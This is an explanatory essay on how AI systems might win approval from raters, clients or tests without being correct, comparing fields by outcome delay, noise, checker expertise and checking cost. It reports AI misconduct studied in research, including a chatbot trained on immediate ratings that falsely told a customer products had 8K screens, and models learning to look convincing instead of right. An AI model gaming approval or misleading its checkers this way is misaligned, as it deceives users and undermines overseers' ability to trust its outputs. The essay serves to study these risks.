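# Ranking fields of work by feedback delay, noise and checking cost to predict where AI gains approval without being right

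## What does it mean for a wrong AI answer to win approval, and why would this happen sooner in some fields?

Approval gaming means gaining approval by looking right instead of being right. An AI system can do this without any intention to mislead. If a language model gives confident, well-organized wrong answers because such answers scored well in training, it is gaming approval just as much as a model that deceives deliberately. This can happen because nobody can compare an answer directly with the truth. Some checker, whether a paid rater, a client, an expert, a suite of software tests or another AI model, has to accept or reject the output, and nearly every checker accepts some wrong outputs.

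How many wrong answers win approval depends heavily on the kind of work. AI can do at least part of these eight jobs: a machine-checked proof, a code change with tests, a tax return, the reading of a screening mammogram, a court brief, a company valuation, a corporate strategy memo and a multi-year policy forecast. The program that verifies a formal proof checks each step and will almost never pass a false proof. Directors can judge whether a strategy memo is well argued, but they may wait years to learn whether its advice was good, and even then they will have trouble separating the effect of the advice from luck. Someone who could measure such differences field by field might be able to predict where convincing wrong answers will first win approval over correct ones.

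### Approval as a score and as a choice

Approval shapes AI systems at two points, the first of which is training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives scores and becomes more likely to produce what scored well. Jan Leike and colleagues pointed out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that, unlike games, most work has no built-in score. Answering email and running a business are examples, so developers use someone's judgment instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters typically compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions are used to score far more outputs than the raters could read. Other developers have an AI judge score answers against a rubric (a written list of criteria), or they run tests.

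*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that a correct evaluation may exist but take too many resources to use often, so training has to run mostly on a less demanding one. With either evaluation, the training algorithm receives only a number, so it reinforces a wrong answer that scores 0.8 as strongly as a correct answer with the same score.

Approval matters again when people choose between finished systems. A user decides which assistant to keep paying for, a firm decides whether to renew a contract, and a developer with two candidate versions may release the one that test users liked better. These choices determine which models spread, though they don't change a model's internals. Buyers have an advantage over raters because they can change their minds long after the scores that shaped the model were fixed. For example, a firm can switch suppliers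 if its AI-prepared tax returns bring in penalty notices. But buyers usually judge a product by its overall performance and may never find out which outputs were wrong.

### Three ways for wrong to beat right

People who say that wrong answers "beat" correct ones may be referring to any of three quantities. Each has its own crossover, the point at which convincing wrong outputs do better than correct ones, and a field can pass one crossover while still far from another.

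A wrong answer wins approval most literally when a checker prefers it to a correct one. Suppose a checker sees 100 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one wrong, and picks the wrong one 55 times. Anything above 50 means the checker prefers wrong answers overall. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn such choices into training scores, sets the gap between two scores equal to the logarithm of the odds of preference. The wrong answer therefore scores ln(55/45), or about 0.20, higher, and training will push the AI toward wrong answers.

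An average can hide areas where wrong answers win more often than right ones. Suppose a checker compares a right and a wrong answer to each of 100 questions. On 80 questions in areas the checker knows, the wrong answer wins 10% of the time. On the other 20, which fall outside those areas, it wins 70% of the time. The wrong answer then wins 8 + 14 = 22 of the 100 comparisons, which looks acceptable even though the scores favor wrong answers on the 20 unfamiliar questions.

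Somebody who has to rely on approved work will care more about how much of it is wrong. Take 100 outputs, of which 60 are correct, and checkers who approve 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. They approve 54 correct outputs and 12 wrong ones, so 12 of the 66 approved outputs, or 18%, are wrong. The 30% is the false approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that a checker approves, and it is easy to confuse with the 18%. In general, if *c* is the share of outputs that are correct, *a* the approval rate for correct outputs and *f* the false approval rate, then

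wrong share of approved work = (1 − *c*)*f* / [*ca* + (1 − *c*)*f*].

The natural crossover is the point where half of the approved outputs are wrong, and whether a field reaches it depends on the difficulty of the work as much as on the checkers. If the same checkers review 100 outputs from a harder task, on which the AI is correct only 20% of the time, they approve 18 correct outputs and 24 wrong ones, so 57% of the approved outputs are wrong. The checkers still approve correct outputs at three times the rate of wrong ones, but most of the outputs they review are wrong. With these approval rates, wrong outputs outnumber correct ones among those approved once fewer than 25% of all outputs are correct. At the original 60%, this could not happen even if the checkers approved every wrong output, because only 40 of the 94 approved outputs, or 43%, would be wrong.

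Return on effort also depends on how much effort each answer takes to produce. Suppose a correct answer takes 10 units of effort and wins approval 90% of the time, while a convincing wrong one takes 2 units and wins approval 30% of the time. The correct answer earns 0.09 approvals per unit and the wrong one 0.15, so a producer who is paid per approval earns more for the same effort by giving wrong answers. To remove that advantage, the checker would have to push the false approval rate below 18% (0.9 × 2/10), which matches the 18% above only by coincidence.

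This result is fragile because it assumes that the producer can spend the saved effort on further jobs and that rejections carry no penalty. Five wrong attempts at a single job take the same 10 units of effort as one correct attempt. If the checker judges each attempt independently, the chance that at least one is approved is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, which is below the 90% for a correct attempt. Penalties matter even more, because the two strategies break even if the producer loses a little under a fifth of an approval's earnings with each rejection, and correct work earns more if the penalty is any larger. The crossover in return on effort should therefore be most likely where the same producer can serve many customers with little extra effort and a rejection does little harm to its reputation.

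### Four measures of a field

Four properties of a field affect how often its checkers make mistakes. Outcome delay is the time between delivering work and the event that shows whether it was right. Outcome noise is variation in results caused by things other than the quality of the work, so good work can fail and bad work can succeed. Checker expertise is how much the checker knows relative to what they need to know to tell a right output from a wrong one. Checking cost is the time and money needed to find out whether an output is correct.

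The last two change as AI improves, even if the field does not. In *The steering problem* (2014), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a million people overseeing a billion or more human-level machines. When human wages are orders of magnitude higher than the cost of running the machines, human checking becomes prohibitively expensive, even if checking each item seems cheap. Christiano also compared the overseer to a physics undergraduate managing a team of world-class physicists.

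The measures also interact, because a prompt, clear outcome can stand in for a skilled checker. *Scalable AI control*, another of Christiano's essays, describes an AI that plans parties better than the user who rates its plans. The AI must therefore produce a plan that looks good to the user, whether or not the party would be good. If the user rated the party the morning after instead of the plan, they would need no expertise. Expertise matters most where outcomes are slow or unclear.

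### Where delay enters

If an outcome arrives after the checker has scored the answer, it cannot affect the score. The checker scores a predicted outcome instead, and the AI's own output helps shape that prediction.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *RLHS*. Let *z* be the rater's state of mind after a conversation with the AI, *s* the state of the world, and *U* the benefit that the rater will eventually get. A rating given on the spot amounts to the expected value of *U*(*s*, *z*), with *s* drawn from the rater's beliefs *b*(*s* | *z*). The conversation shapes *z*, which shapes those beliefs, so an AI can raise its score either by helping the rater get a better result or by giving them a more favorable impression of the same result. They propose drawing *s* from a source that the conversation has not affected. The rater's state of mind then affects the score only through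 what they go on to do, so a more favorable impression alone does not raise it.

To test this, the researchers simulated a shop where the chatbot could see the features of three products and the customer could not. A larger language model played the customer, who had a requirement such as an 8K screen, and supplied the ratings. When those ratings came straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily during training while the customer's real benefit fell below zero, on a scale where a purchase that fails the requirement counts as −1 and no purchase as 0. One chatbot trained this way told a customer that two of the products had 8K screens when none did. When the simulated customers gave ratings only after learning what they had bought, both satisfaction and real benefit rose during training.

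Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots with 200 people. Straight after the conversation, people rated the chatbot trained on immediate ratings 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained with hindsight 3.69, which is practically a tie. Once buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement, the averages were 2.65 and 3.71. The share who regretted the purchase, judged by whether they chose to return it, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second. The tie matters most for approval gaming because, although the immediate ratings did not clearly favor wrong answers over correct ones, they also gave no basis for training toward the more truthful chatbot.

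The delay in this experiment was only minutes. The training score therefore depends on whether the rating comes before or after the outcome, and a shopping tip can be rated too early just as a ten-year forecast can. The length of the delay matters for correcting the error later, because it affects whether a developer can wait for the outcome before scoring the answer and how soon disappointed buyers leave.

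Developers can sometimes avoid even a long delay by training on old cases, such as archived mammograms from women whose later diagnoses are on record. This works badly for strategy memos, because past records show what happened under the strategy the company adopted, not what would happen under the one the model has just proposed. Simulated outcomes like those Liang and colleagues used could in principle supply the missing result, but a decade of an industry is much harder to simulate than a purchase.

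### Verifier's law and its converse

The best-known claim about checkability and AI concerns progress, and it is an optimistic one. In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei listed five properties that make a task verifiable:

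1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many checks can run at the same time.
4. The verdict tracks the quality of the solution closely.
5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are.

A sudoku is slow to solve but trivial to check. Anyone can propose a new diet, such as eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it would benefit the general population. Wei also noted that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests, so a field's place on the scale can change.

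"Proportional" is best read loosely, since Wei gives no units, and the evidence is weaker than the claim. Wei observes that AI has so far solved most proposed benchmarks and that nearly all the popular ones are easy to check. But Wei also says that hard-to-check tasks seldom become popular benchmarks, so there is little systematic record of how AI has done on them.

The list also leaves out who does the checking. One of Wei's examples of easy verification is a website like Instagram, which took engineers years to build but which any layperson can quickly confirm is working. A layperson who sees the photos load still cannot tell whether the site stores passwords securely, so a builder who answered only to laypeople would have no reason to fix careless password storage.

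The converse hypothesis is that where checking is slow, noisy, costly or beyond the checker's knowledge, AI will get better at winning approval before it gets better at being right, and that this will happen soonest where these conditions are worst. The hypothesis needs a premise beyond verifier's law, which would still hold if AI wrote mediocre strategy memos and everyone could see they were mediocre. The added premise is that convincing a checker is itself an easily verified task. A rater can tell in moments whether an answer is convincing, and an AI judge can make that judgment thousands of times. By Wei's reasoning, AI should therefore improve quickly at convincing people in every field, but at being correct only in fields where the check is good.

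The idea predates the law and seems to have first appeared in alignment writing in *The Steering Problem* (2014). Christiano warned there that an AI told to maximize satisfaction with a conference would give us "what we measure", since a thorough evaluation would add greatly to the cost and a superficial one would produce a conference optimized for superficial metrics. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he extended the warning to society, arguing that trial and error can teach a machine to persuade Bob to vote for Alice but not to help Bob work out whether he should.

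A ranking of fields by checkability could predict where AI will win approval without being right only if two further conditions hold. First, the checkers' errors must follow a pattern that a model can learn in training, rather than being random. Second, developers must train models hard enough in poorly checked fields for approval and correctness to diverge there. At present, they concentrate training on fields that are easy to check.

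## How long do outcomes take to expose bad work?

Bad work is safe from exposure until its results come in, and often for some time afterward, because people can put a poor result down to bad luck. Outcome delay determines when the first result arrives. Outcome noise determines how many results it takes before luck stops being a plausible explanation. Together they give a rough estimate:

time to exposure = outcome delay + (cases needed ÷ cases per unit of time)

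The delay counts only once toward the estimate because cases usually overlap. A clinic that waits two years to learn whether it read a mammogram correctly keeps reading others in the meantime. When each case must finish before the next begins, as with successive strategies at one company, the delay recurs with every case, so the estimate is far too low.

### Cases needed

Suppose a firm gives *n* cases to an AI assistant and *n* similar cases to its staff, and their true success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂. Luck will move the observed gap between them around the true gap, typically by about one standard error, which is √([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/*n*). Researchers conventionally call a gap significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, since two equally good producers would show a gap that large only 5% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing that threshold (80% "power"),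 the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors wide, or 2.80 in total. Setting *p*₁ − *p*₂ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

cases needed per group = 2.80² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This is the standard formula for comparing two proportions, given in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* (Gan, 2025).

If one producer succeeds 90% of the time and the other 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.24)/0.09, or about 29 cases each. Telling 55% from 50% takes about 1,560 cases each, because the gap is one-sixth as wide and the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. Telling a 2% failure rate from a 1% rate takes about 2,300 cases each. One rate is double the other, but failures are so rare that 1,000 cases from each producer would include only about 20 failures from one and 10 from the other.

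In the last example, suppose outcomes take two years and each producer handles 100 cases a year. Exposing bad work would then take 2 + 2,300/100, or 25 years. At 10,000 cases a year, it would take 2.2 years, nearly all of it spent waiting for outcomes.

| True rates | Cases per group | Years at 100 cases a year | Years at 10,000 cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% success | about 29 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
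| 55% and 50% success | about 1,560 | 17.6 | 2.2 |
| 2% and 1% failure | about 2,300 | 25 | 2.2 |

A large number of cases can overcome noise, but it doesn't shorten the delay. Noise matters so much because it narrows the gap between the success rates of good and bad work. Suppose good work succeeds 90% of the time and bad work 60% when quality decides the result, but outside events decide four cases out of five, with even odds of success. The overall success rates are then 58% and 52%, and a firm needs about 1,075 cases per group to tell them apart, instead of the 29 it would need without the noise.

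The figure of 29 cases is only approximate. By Gan's rule of thumb, the formula needs at least five expected failures and five expected successes in each group, and the better producer would have only about three failures in 29 cases. With an 80% chance of detection, the firm would also miss a real difference one time in five. Comparing the AI with a known standard takes fewer cases. If the normal failure rate is known to be 1%, about 980 cases are enough to detect a rate of 2%.

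The formula also treats cases as independent, and Gan warns that clustered cases provide less information than the same number of independent ones. AI errors are likely to cluster, since copies of one model may misread the same tax rule in thousands of returns. That could make the model's overall error rate harder to estimate, but one client who discovers the mistake can expose it in all the other returns.

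If good work never fails, a single failure proves the work was bad, and there is no need to compare failure rates. If bad work fails 10% of the time, 16 cases give an 81% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.9¹⁶). This is why fields with no outcome noise expose bad producers far sooner, whatever the delay.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast cancer screening is a good test of the estimate because researchers have counted the delayed outcomes. Some cancers, called interval cancers, surface between screenings and indicate what a reading may have missed up to two years earlier.

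*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, an AI system sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, 12% fewer than the 1.76 per 1,000 in the standard group.

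Even with so many women, the 12% reduction was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, and if AI support made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The trial did achieve its main aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%. But ecancer's news report *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presented the reduction as an established benefit.

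According to ecancer's report, the trial found 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 among 52,872 in the other. If those were the true rates, the formula would require about 570,000 women per group to detect the difference, more than ten times as many as took part. At the trial's pace of roughly 32,000 women per group per year, enrollment would take 18 years, and the last results would arrive two years later.

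A larger drop in accuracy would show up much sooner. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a study of more than 250,000 Danish mammograms, checked readings against either a biopsy-proven cancer or 24 months without one. The first radiologist alone caught 63.7% of cancers, and two radiologists with a procedure for settling disagreements caught 73.9%. To detect that some of its clinics were performing at the lower level and others at the higher, a screening program would need about 320 cancers per group. At the rate of cancer in the Swedish comparison group, that means about 48,000 women per group, or three and a half years at the trial's pace, including the two-year wait. The same field can take three and a half years or twenty to expose worse work, depending on how much worse it is.

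Analysis and publication add to these times. The trial's results appeared in January 2026, nearly five years after the first women enrolled in April 2021 and about a year after the last women's two-year follow-up ended. They describe a system used in 2021 and 2022. If a supplier replaces its software every year, results for any one version will come several versions too late to affect which one a hospital buys.

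Interval cancers are also an incomplete measure of whether screening helped. Sánchez (2026) points out in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's published analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening, against 5.0 without it. That difference was statistically significant and could be measured without a two-year wait. But some of the extra cancers may have been harmless, so the early result can't show how much the women benefited.

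### Outcomes that never arrive

The time-to-exposure estimate covers only cases that eventually have an outcome, and many never do. Tax authorities, for example, leave most returns unexamined. If they examine a random 1% of returns, a preparer who files 10,000 a year gets only 100 verdicts a year. If each verdict takes three years, it will take about 26 years to tell two such preparers apart when one has a 2% failure rate and the other 1%.

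Other outcomes are still pending, and analysts often mishandle them. Suppose a software company wants to know how many of its AI-written code changes prove to have a serious bug within two years. It has 100 changes on record, and users find bugs in 10 of them during the first year. Another 40 have shown no bug but are only a year old. Users find bugs in 10 of the remaining 50 during the second year.

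If the company counts the 40 recent changes as sound, it gets a two-year bug rate of 20 out of 100, or 20%. If it drops them, it gets 20 out of 60, or 33%. Both figures are wrong because the recent changes provide information about the first year but not the second. Survival analysis, which statisticians developed to study times to death or illness, includes each case for as long as someone has observed it. In the first year 90 of 100 changes survived, and in the second 40 of 50 did. The estimated chance of surviving both years is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the estimated bug rate is 28%. This calculation is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, and statisticians call the 40 recent changes right-censored.

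Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, measured the error caused by dropping pending cases. They simulated 1,000 cases in which the true median time to the event was 25 units and about 31% of cases were still pending when observation stopped. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which accounts for pending cases, was 25.1. Dropping those cases lowered the median to 22.1, because slow cases are the most likely to be pending. A company that drops pending cases will therefore believe that bad work comes to light faster than it does.

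The correct share changes if the outcome can no longer happen. Suppose the 40 changes belonged to a product that the company withdrew after a year. Their bugs will never surface, so the share that users find within two years really is 20%. Statisticians call the withdrawal a competing risk. Treating it as censoring would give 28% again, because that assumes the withdrawn changes kept producing bugs like the others. Alligon and colleagues cite a study of stem-cell transplants in which this mistake raised the estimated five-year risk of relapse from 31.6% to 51.5%, by treating patients who had died as if they could still relapse. The same problem arises for court briefs when lawsuits settle before a ruling, and for corporate strategies when companies are taken over.

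Survival methods also rely on the assumption that pending cases resemble resolved ones. This fails if, say, managers delay reviewing projects they know are in trouble. Sampling only survivors adds another bias. Alligon and colleagues cite a study in which Oscar winners appeared to live almost four years longer than other actors, partly because the winners had to live long enough to win. Similarly, judging old strategy memos only by companies still in business makes bad strategies look safer than they were.

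Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI-written work. *Will It Survive?* (2026), a study of code in open-source projects, measures the time from when a project accepts a piece of code to when a later edit changes or deletes it. Code still untouched on December 31, 2025 counts as right-censored. This handles the delay well, but edits are a noisy sign of defects, because programmers also edit sound code to add features or keep up with other software.

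### Delays and noise in the eight tasks

The eight example tasks run from almost instant exposure to outcomes that may never give a clear verdict.

| Task | Event that can expose bad work | Delay | Main sources of outcome noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The proof checker rejects a step | Seconds to hours | None |
| Code change with tests | A test fails, or users later find a bug | Minutes for tests, months or years for bugs | Little in tests; later edits have many causes |
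| Tax return | The tax authority challenges it | Usually up to three years in the US | Chance of an audit |
| Screening mammogram | Cancer appears before the next screening | Up to two years | Many of these cancers were not visible earlier |
| Court brief | A judge rejects the argument, or a higher court reverses | Months to years | The facts, the judge, settlements |
| Company valuation | The company is sold, or its later earnings come in | Months to a decade | Markets, interest rates, new management |
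| Strategy memo | The company's results | Years | Competitors, the economy, poor execution |
| Multi-year policy forecast | The forecast date arrives | The length of the forecast | Unlikely events sometimes happen |

Only the mammogram row is based on measured outcomes. The tax figure is a limit set by US law, and the typical audit may begin well before it. The Internal Revenue Service generally has three years after filing to assess more tax, six if the return omits a large enough share of income, and unlimited time for fraud. The entries for code, briefs, valuations and memos are rough judgments about how people use such work, good enough to separate minutes from years but not to rank two tasks whose outcomes both take years.

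The mammogram row shows that an outcome can look clear and still be noisy evidence about the quality of the work. ecancer cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted only 20–30% of interval cancers at the previous screening, so one such cancer is weak evidence that someone misread the image. A hospital that blamed radiologists for every interval cancer would be wrong most of the time, and it would need many cases to identify a radiologist who really was careless.

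For forecasts, the delay is known in advance, but a single outcome proves little. If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been sound. Suppose one forecaster is right about 70% of the events they call likely, and another is right about 60%. Telling them apart takes about 350 such forecasts from each. If each makes 50 a year about events five years away, the comparison takes 12 years.

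In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein describe Philip Tetlock's study of expert political judgment. It was not obvious at the outset how the experts would do, but fifteen years later it was clear that they had predicted long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. During those years, governments and companies had no comparable evidence about the experts they were paying.

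Bad strategy memos take the longest to expose because a company gets so few results. Suppose one adviser gives good advice 90% of the time and another 60%, and a board alternates between their memos, following each for three years. Testing even 29 memos from each adviser would take 174 years. Pooling results across companies would be faster, but companies differ in so many ways that the comparison would be noisier.

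### What experience can teach

Kahneman and Klein set two main conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The cues people can observe must have a stable relationship with what happens next, which they call a "high-validity" environment. People must also have an adequate opportunity to learn those relationships through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. They can sometimes tell that an infant has a dangerous infection before the blood tests come back positive, and the later tests confirm or correct their impression. Validity can be high even when individual outcomes are uncertain. A good poker player often loses a hand, but better bets win more often over many hands, and a player sees many hands in an evening. Kahneman and Klein put individual share prices and long-term political events at the other extreme,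 where outcomes are effectively unpredictable. They argue that if public information could predict a share's performance, the price would already reflect it.

A person can be skilled at one task and unskilled at a closely related one. Financial analysts, for instance, may judge a company's commercial prospects well without being able to tell whether its shares are underpriced. The quick, regular feedback they get about sales and profits can make them too confident in a valuation that nobody will test for years.

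Feedback can also mislead when a prediction causes its own outcome. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. The physician tested each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue and, without washing his hands between patients, gave them the disease. The predictions soon came true, which seemed to confirm his intuition even though he had caused the infections. Strategy advice can confirm itself in a milder way if a company withholds money from a division after a memo calls it hopeless.

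People may also ignore clear feedback. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman helped select candidates for officer training. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but Kahneman still felt sure of each new one. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy, so it is a poor substitute for an outcome that has not arrived.

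AI may succeed where human intuition fails. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared human judgment with statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, people did better in 8, and the two did about equally well in 65. Formulas can pick up weak patterns and apply them consistently, so an AI trained on many past loans could become good at predicting defaults even though no single loan officer sees enough of them to learn the same patterns. It would need a measurable outcome, many similar cases and fairly stable conditions. Loans meet these requirements far better than corporate strategies do.

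The idea of a crossover means less where outcomes are unpredictable, because a convincing forecast cannot displace better ones if no forecast is better than chance. The mistake in such a field is claiming to know the outcome, and people may be reluctant to accept the correct answer, which is that nobody can tell.

### What people learn when no outcome arrives

Kahneman and Klein were writing about experts with years of practice. Jones, Wong and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether ordinary users learn which AI assistants to trust (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 2026). Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

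The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend. In the first four chats, this was always the right answer, always the wrong one, or an even mix of the two. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the person's original answer. People in the feedback groups learned the correct answer after every chat, and the others got no feedback. The table shows how many people adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth chat.

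| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Adviser had been always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: another person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Experiment 1 tested 123 students and Experiment 2 tested 128. In both, the fifth question was one the students had felt unsure about. Students who got feedback followed the always-right adviser more than the always-wrong one, while those who got none followed all three advisers almost equally. The experiments took place at different times, so the groups might have differed in other ways.

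Experiment 3 removed that doubt by randomly assigning 420 students to get feedback or not. It also made persuasion harder, because the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The adviser was therefore always wrong about it. With feedback, 67% followed an adviser that had been right in all four earlier chats, and 21% followed one that had been wrong in all four. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. That ten-point difference is well within what chance would produce (p = 0.35), so it shows that students failed to tell the two advisers apart, not that they preferred the worse one.

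With feedback, 67% of students gave up a correct answer because an adviser with a perfect record told them to. Without feedback, only 38% gave way to an equally accurate adviser. So although feedback protected people from an adviser that was always wrong, it made them more likely to follow the first mistake of one that had always been right. If an AI system is reliable wherever its users can see the outcome, they might likewise trust it without good reason where they can't.

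About half of the students in Experiment 3 saw a hint instead of a conversation, such as "The correct answer is" followed by one of the options. Far fewer of them changed their minds, but the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25% followed a source that had been right and 6% followed one that had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People seem to need outcomes to judge even a source this simple.

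Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave everyone feedback. Across all five chats, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. A perfect record helped the AI much more than it helped a human adviser. In the first chat, before there was any record to judge, 83% of the people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer, compared with 50% for human advisers. Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in AI advisers starts high and falls when they see mistakes, so a field without visible outcomes lacks the main thing that would lower that trust.

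Even without feedback, people could partly tell the AI's correct arguments from its wrong ones. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when people in the no-feedback group disagreed with the AI, they gave in to 81% of its correct arguments and only 48% of its wrong ones. But resisting an adviser's wrong answers did not make them trust that adviser less on the final question. People also sometimes followed advisers they distrusted. In Experiment 1, students rated the always-wrong adviser only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% took its advice in the last chat.

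### From five chats to years of delay

Experiments with five short chats can show that people don't learn which adviser is bad when they never see outcomes, and random assignment makes it clear that the missing feedback is the reason. But participants got feedback either immediately or not at all, so the experiments can't show how learning changes as outcomes take longer.

Years of use could make people better or worse at judging an assistant. They would have hundreds of conversations instead of five, and they would hear about failures from colleagues, auditors and the press. They would also have money or health at stake, whereas these participants earned nothing extra for being right. But people forget what an assistant advised, and staff move on. The assistant may also be withdrawn. OpenAI retired GPT-4.5 during this research, and the researchers had to use GPT-5 for the last experiment.

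The experiments also left out most outcome noise. An adviser that is wrong four times out of four is about as easy to expose as possible. If two advisers instead failed 2% and 1% of the time, most people would see neither fail in five cases, so even immediate and perfect feedback would teach them almost nothing. Jones and colleagues' results for the feedback groups are therefore close to a best case for learning from so few outcomes.

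When a late outcome arrives, people still have to work out what caused it. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval battle game lasting up to seven minutes. Every minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defense and another how many to use for attack. Players changed their strategy more after a bad final score than after a good one, but they often changed decisions that had little to do with the failure or blamed the wrong adviser. The experiment had no comparison group that learned the effect of each decision separately, so it cannot show how much of the confusion came from delay and how much from having two advisers. A company reviewing a failed strategy after five years has many more decisions to sort through, and many of the people who made them may have left.

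## How does the checker's expertise change what gets approved?

When an outcome will arrive too late to matter, approval depends on what the checker can see in the work itself. An experienced tax accountant may notice a misapplied rule that the client would miss, so a return with that error is more likely to be approved if the client checks it than if the accountant does.

Researchers can measure expertise by having several experts judge the same outputs and counting how often they agree. They can also calculate a checker's false approval rate by comparing the checker's verdicts with those of an audit, a slower check whose verdicts they treat as the truth. Agreement is easier to measure because nobody has to establish the right answer, but it is weaker evidence. Disagreement on a question with one right answer shows that at least one expert is wrong, but experts who agree may all be wrong.

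### How often experts agree

Agreement between checkers varies widely even within medicine. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gathered physicians' scores for doctors' and AI models' answers to clinical cases. Physicians who scored the same answer gave it nearly the same mark 67% to 95% of the time, depending on the task.

Financial analysts do much worse on a stricter test. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) took pairs of valuations that different professionals had built for the same company and graded one using the other as the answer key. They compared up to nine quantities, such as forecast revenue and value per share, with a tolerance for each. The median score was 0.33, so a typical valuation matched the other on only a third of the quantities.

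In law, *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) had legal experts rate from 1 to 5 how likely it was that fictional AI systems complied with particular articles of the EU's AI Act. In biomedical research, *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports how experts answered multiple-choice questions about 24 papers on a possible viral cause of breast cancer.

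| Field | Statistic | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical cases | Share of scores within 1 point on a 0–5 scale, or within 10% on other scales | 67% to 95%, by task | Buckley and colleagues |
| Clinical cases | Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.66 to 0.92, by task | Buckley and colleagues |
| Financial models | Median share of quantities within tolerance | 0.33 | Lu and colleagues |
| Legal compliance | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.651 | Marino and colleagues |
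| Biomedical research | Share of questions on which at least two of three experts agreed | 92% | *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* |
| Biomedical research | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.34 | *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* |

These statistics are not interchangeable, so the table can't be used to rank the four fields. Kappa and alpha correct for chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The correction matters most when nearly all verdicts are the same. Two checkers who each approve 95% of outputs at random will agree about 90% of the time, but their kappa will be about zero.

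The two biomedical rows describe the same ratings. The 92% is less impressive than it looks, because if three people chose at random among four options, at least two would agree 62.5% of the time. But the researchers thought a single dissenting answer lowered alpha too much when only three people rate each question, and they devised their own measures instead.

The ranking of the clinical tasks by physician agreement depends on the statistic. Physicians had their lowest percentage agreement, 67%, on a diagnostic task marked out of 19, but that task also had the highest kappa, 0.92. On emergency-department cases, percentage agreement was 88% and kappa was 0.66. The kappa uses quadratic weighting, which penalizes large disagreements far more than small ones, and on a long scale two physicians' scores can fall outside the 10% tolerance without being far apart.

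Analysts can also disagree without anyone having made a mistake. In Lu and colleagues' data, analysts agreed on the risk-free interest rate, which they can look up, in 66% of comparisons. They agreed on the company's overall cost of capital, which depends on their view of its risk, in only 13%. The median gap between two professionals' values per share was 25%. Even if every analyst was competent, bad work can be approved when gaps are this large, because a client can't reject a valuation merely for being 25% away from someone else's.

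Lu and colleagues therefore score the cost of capital an AI assumes against the range that professionals use. This can catch a wild assumption, but not a mistake that most of the profession makes.

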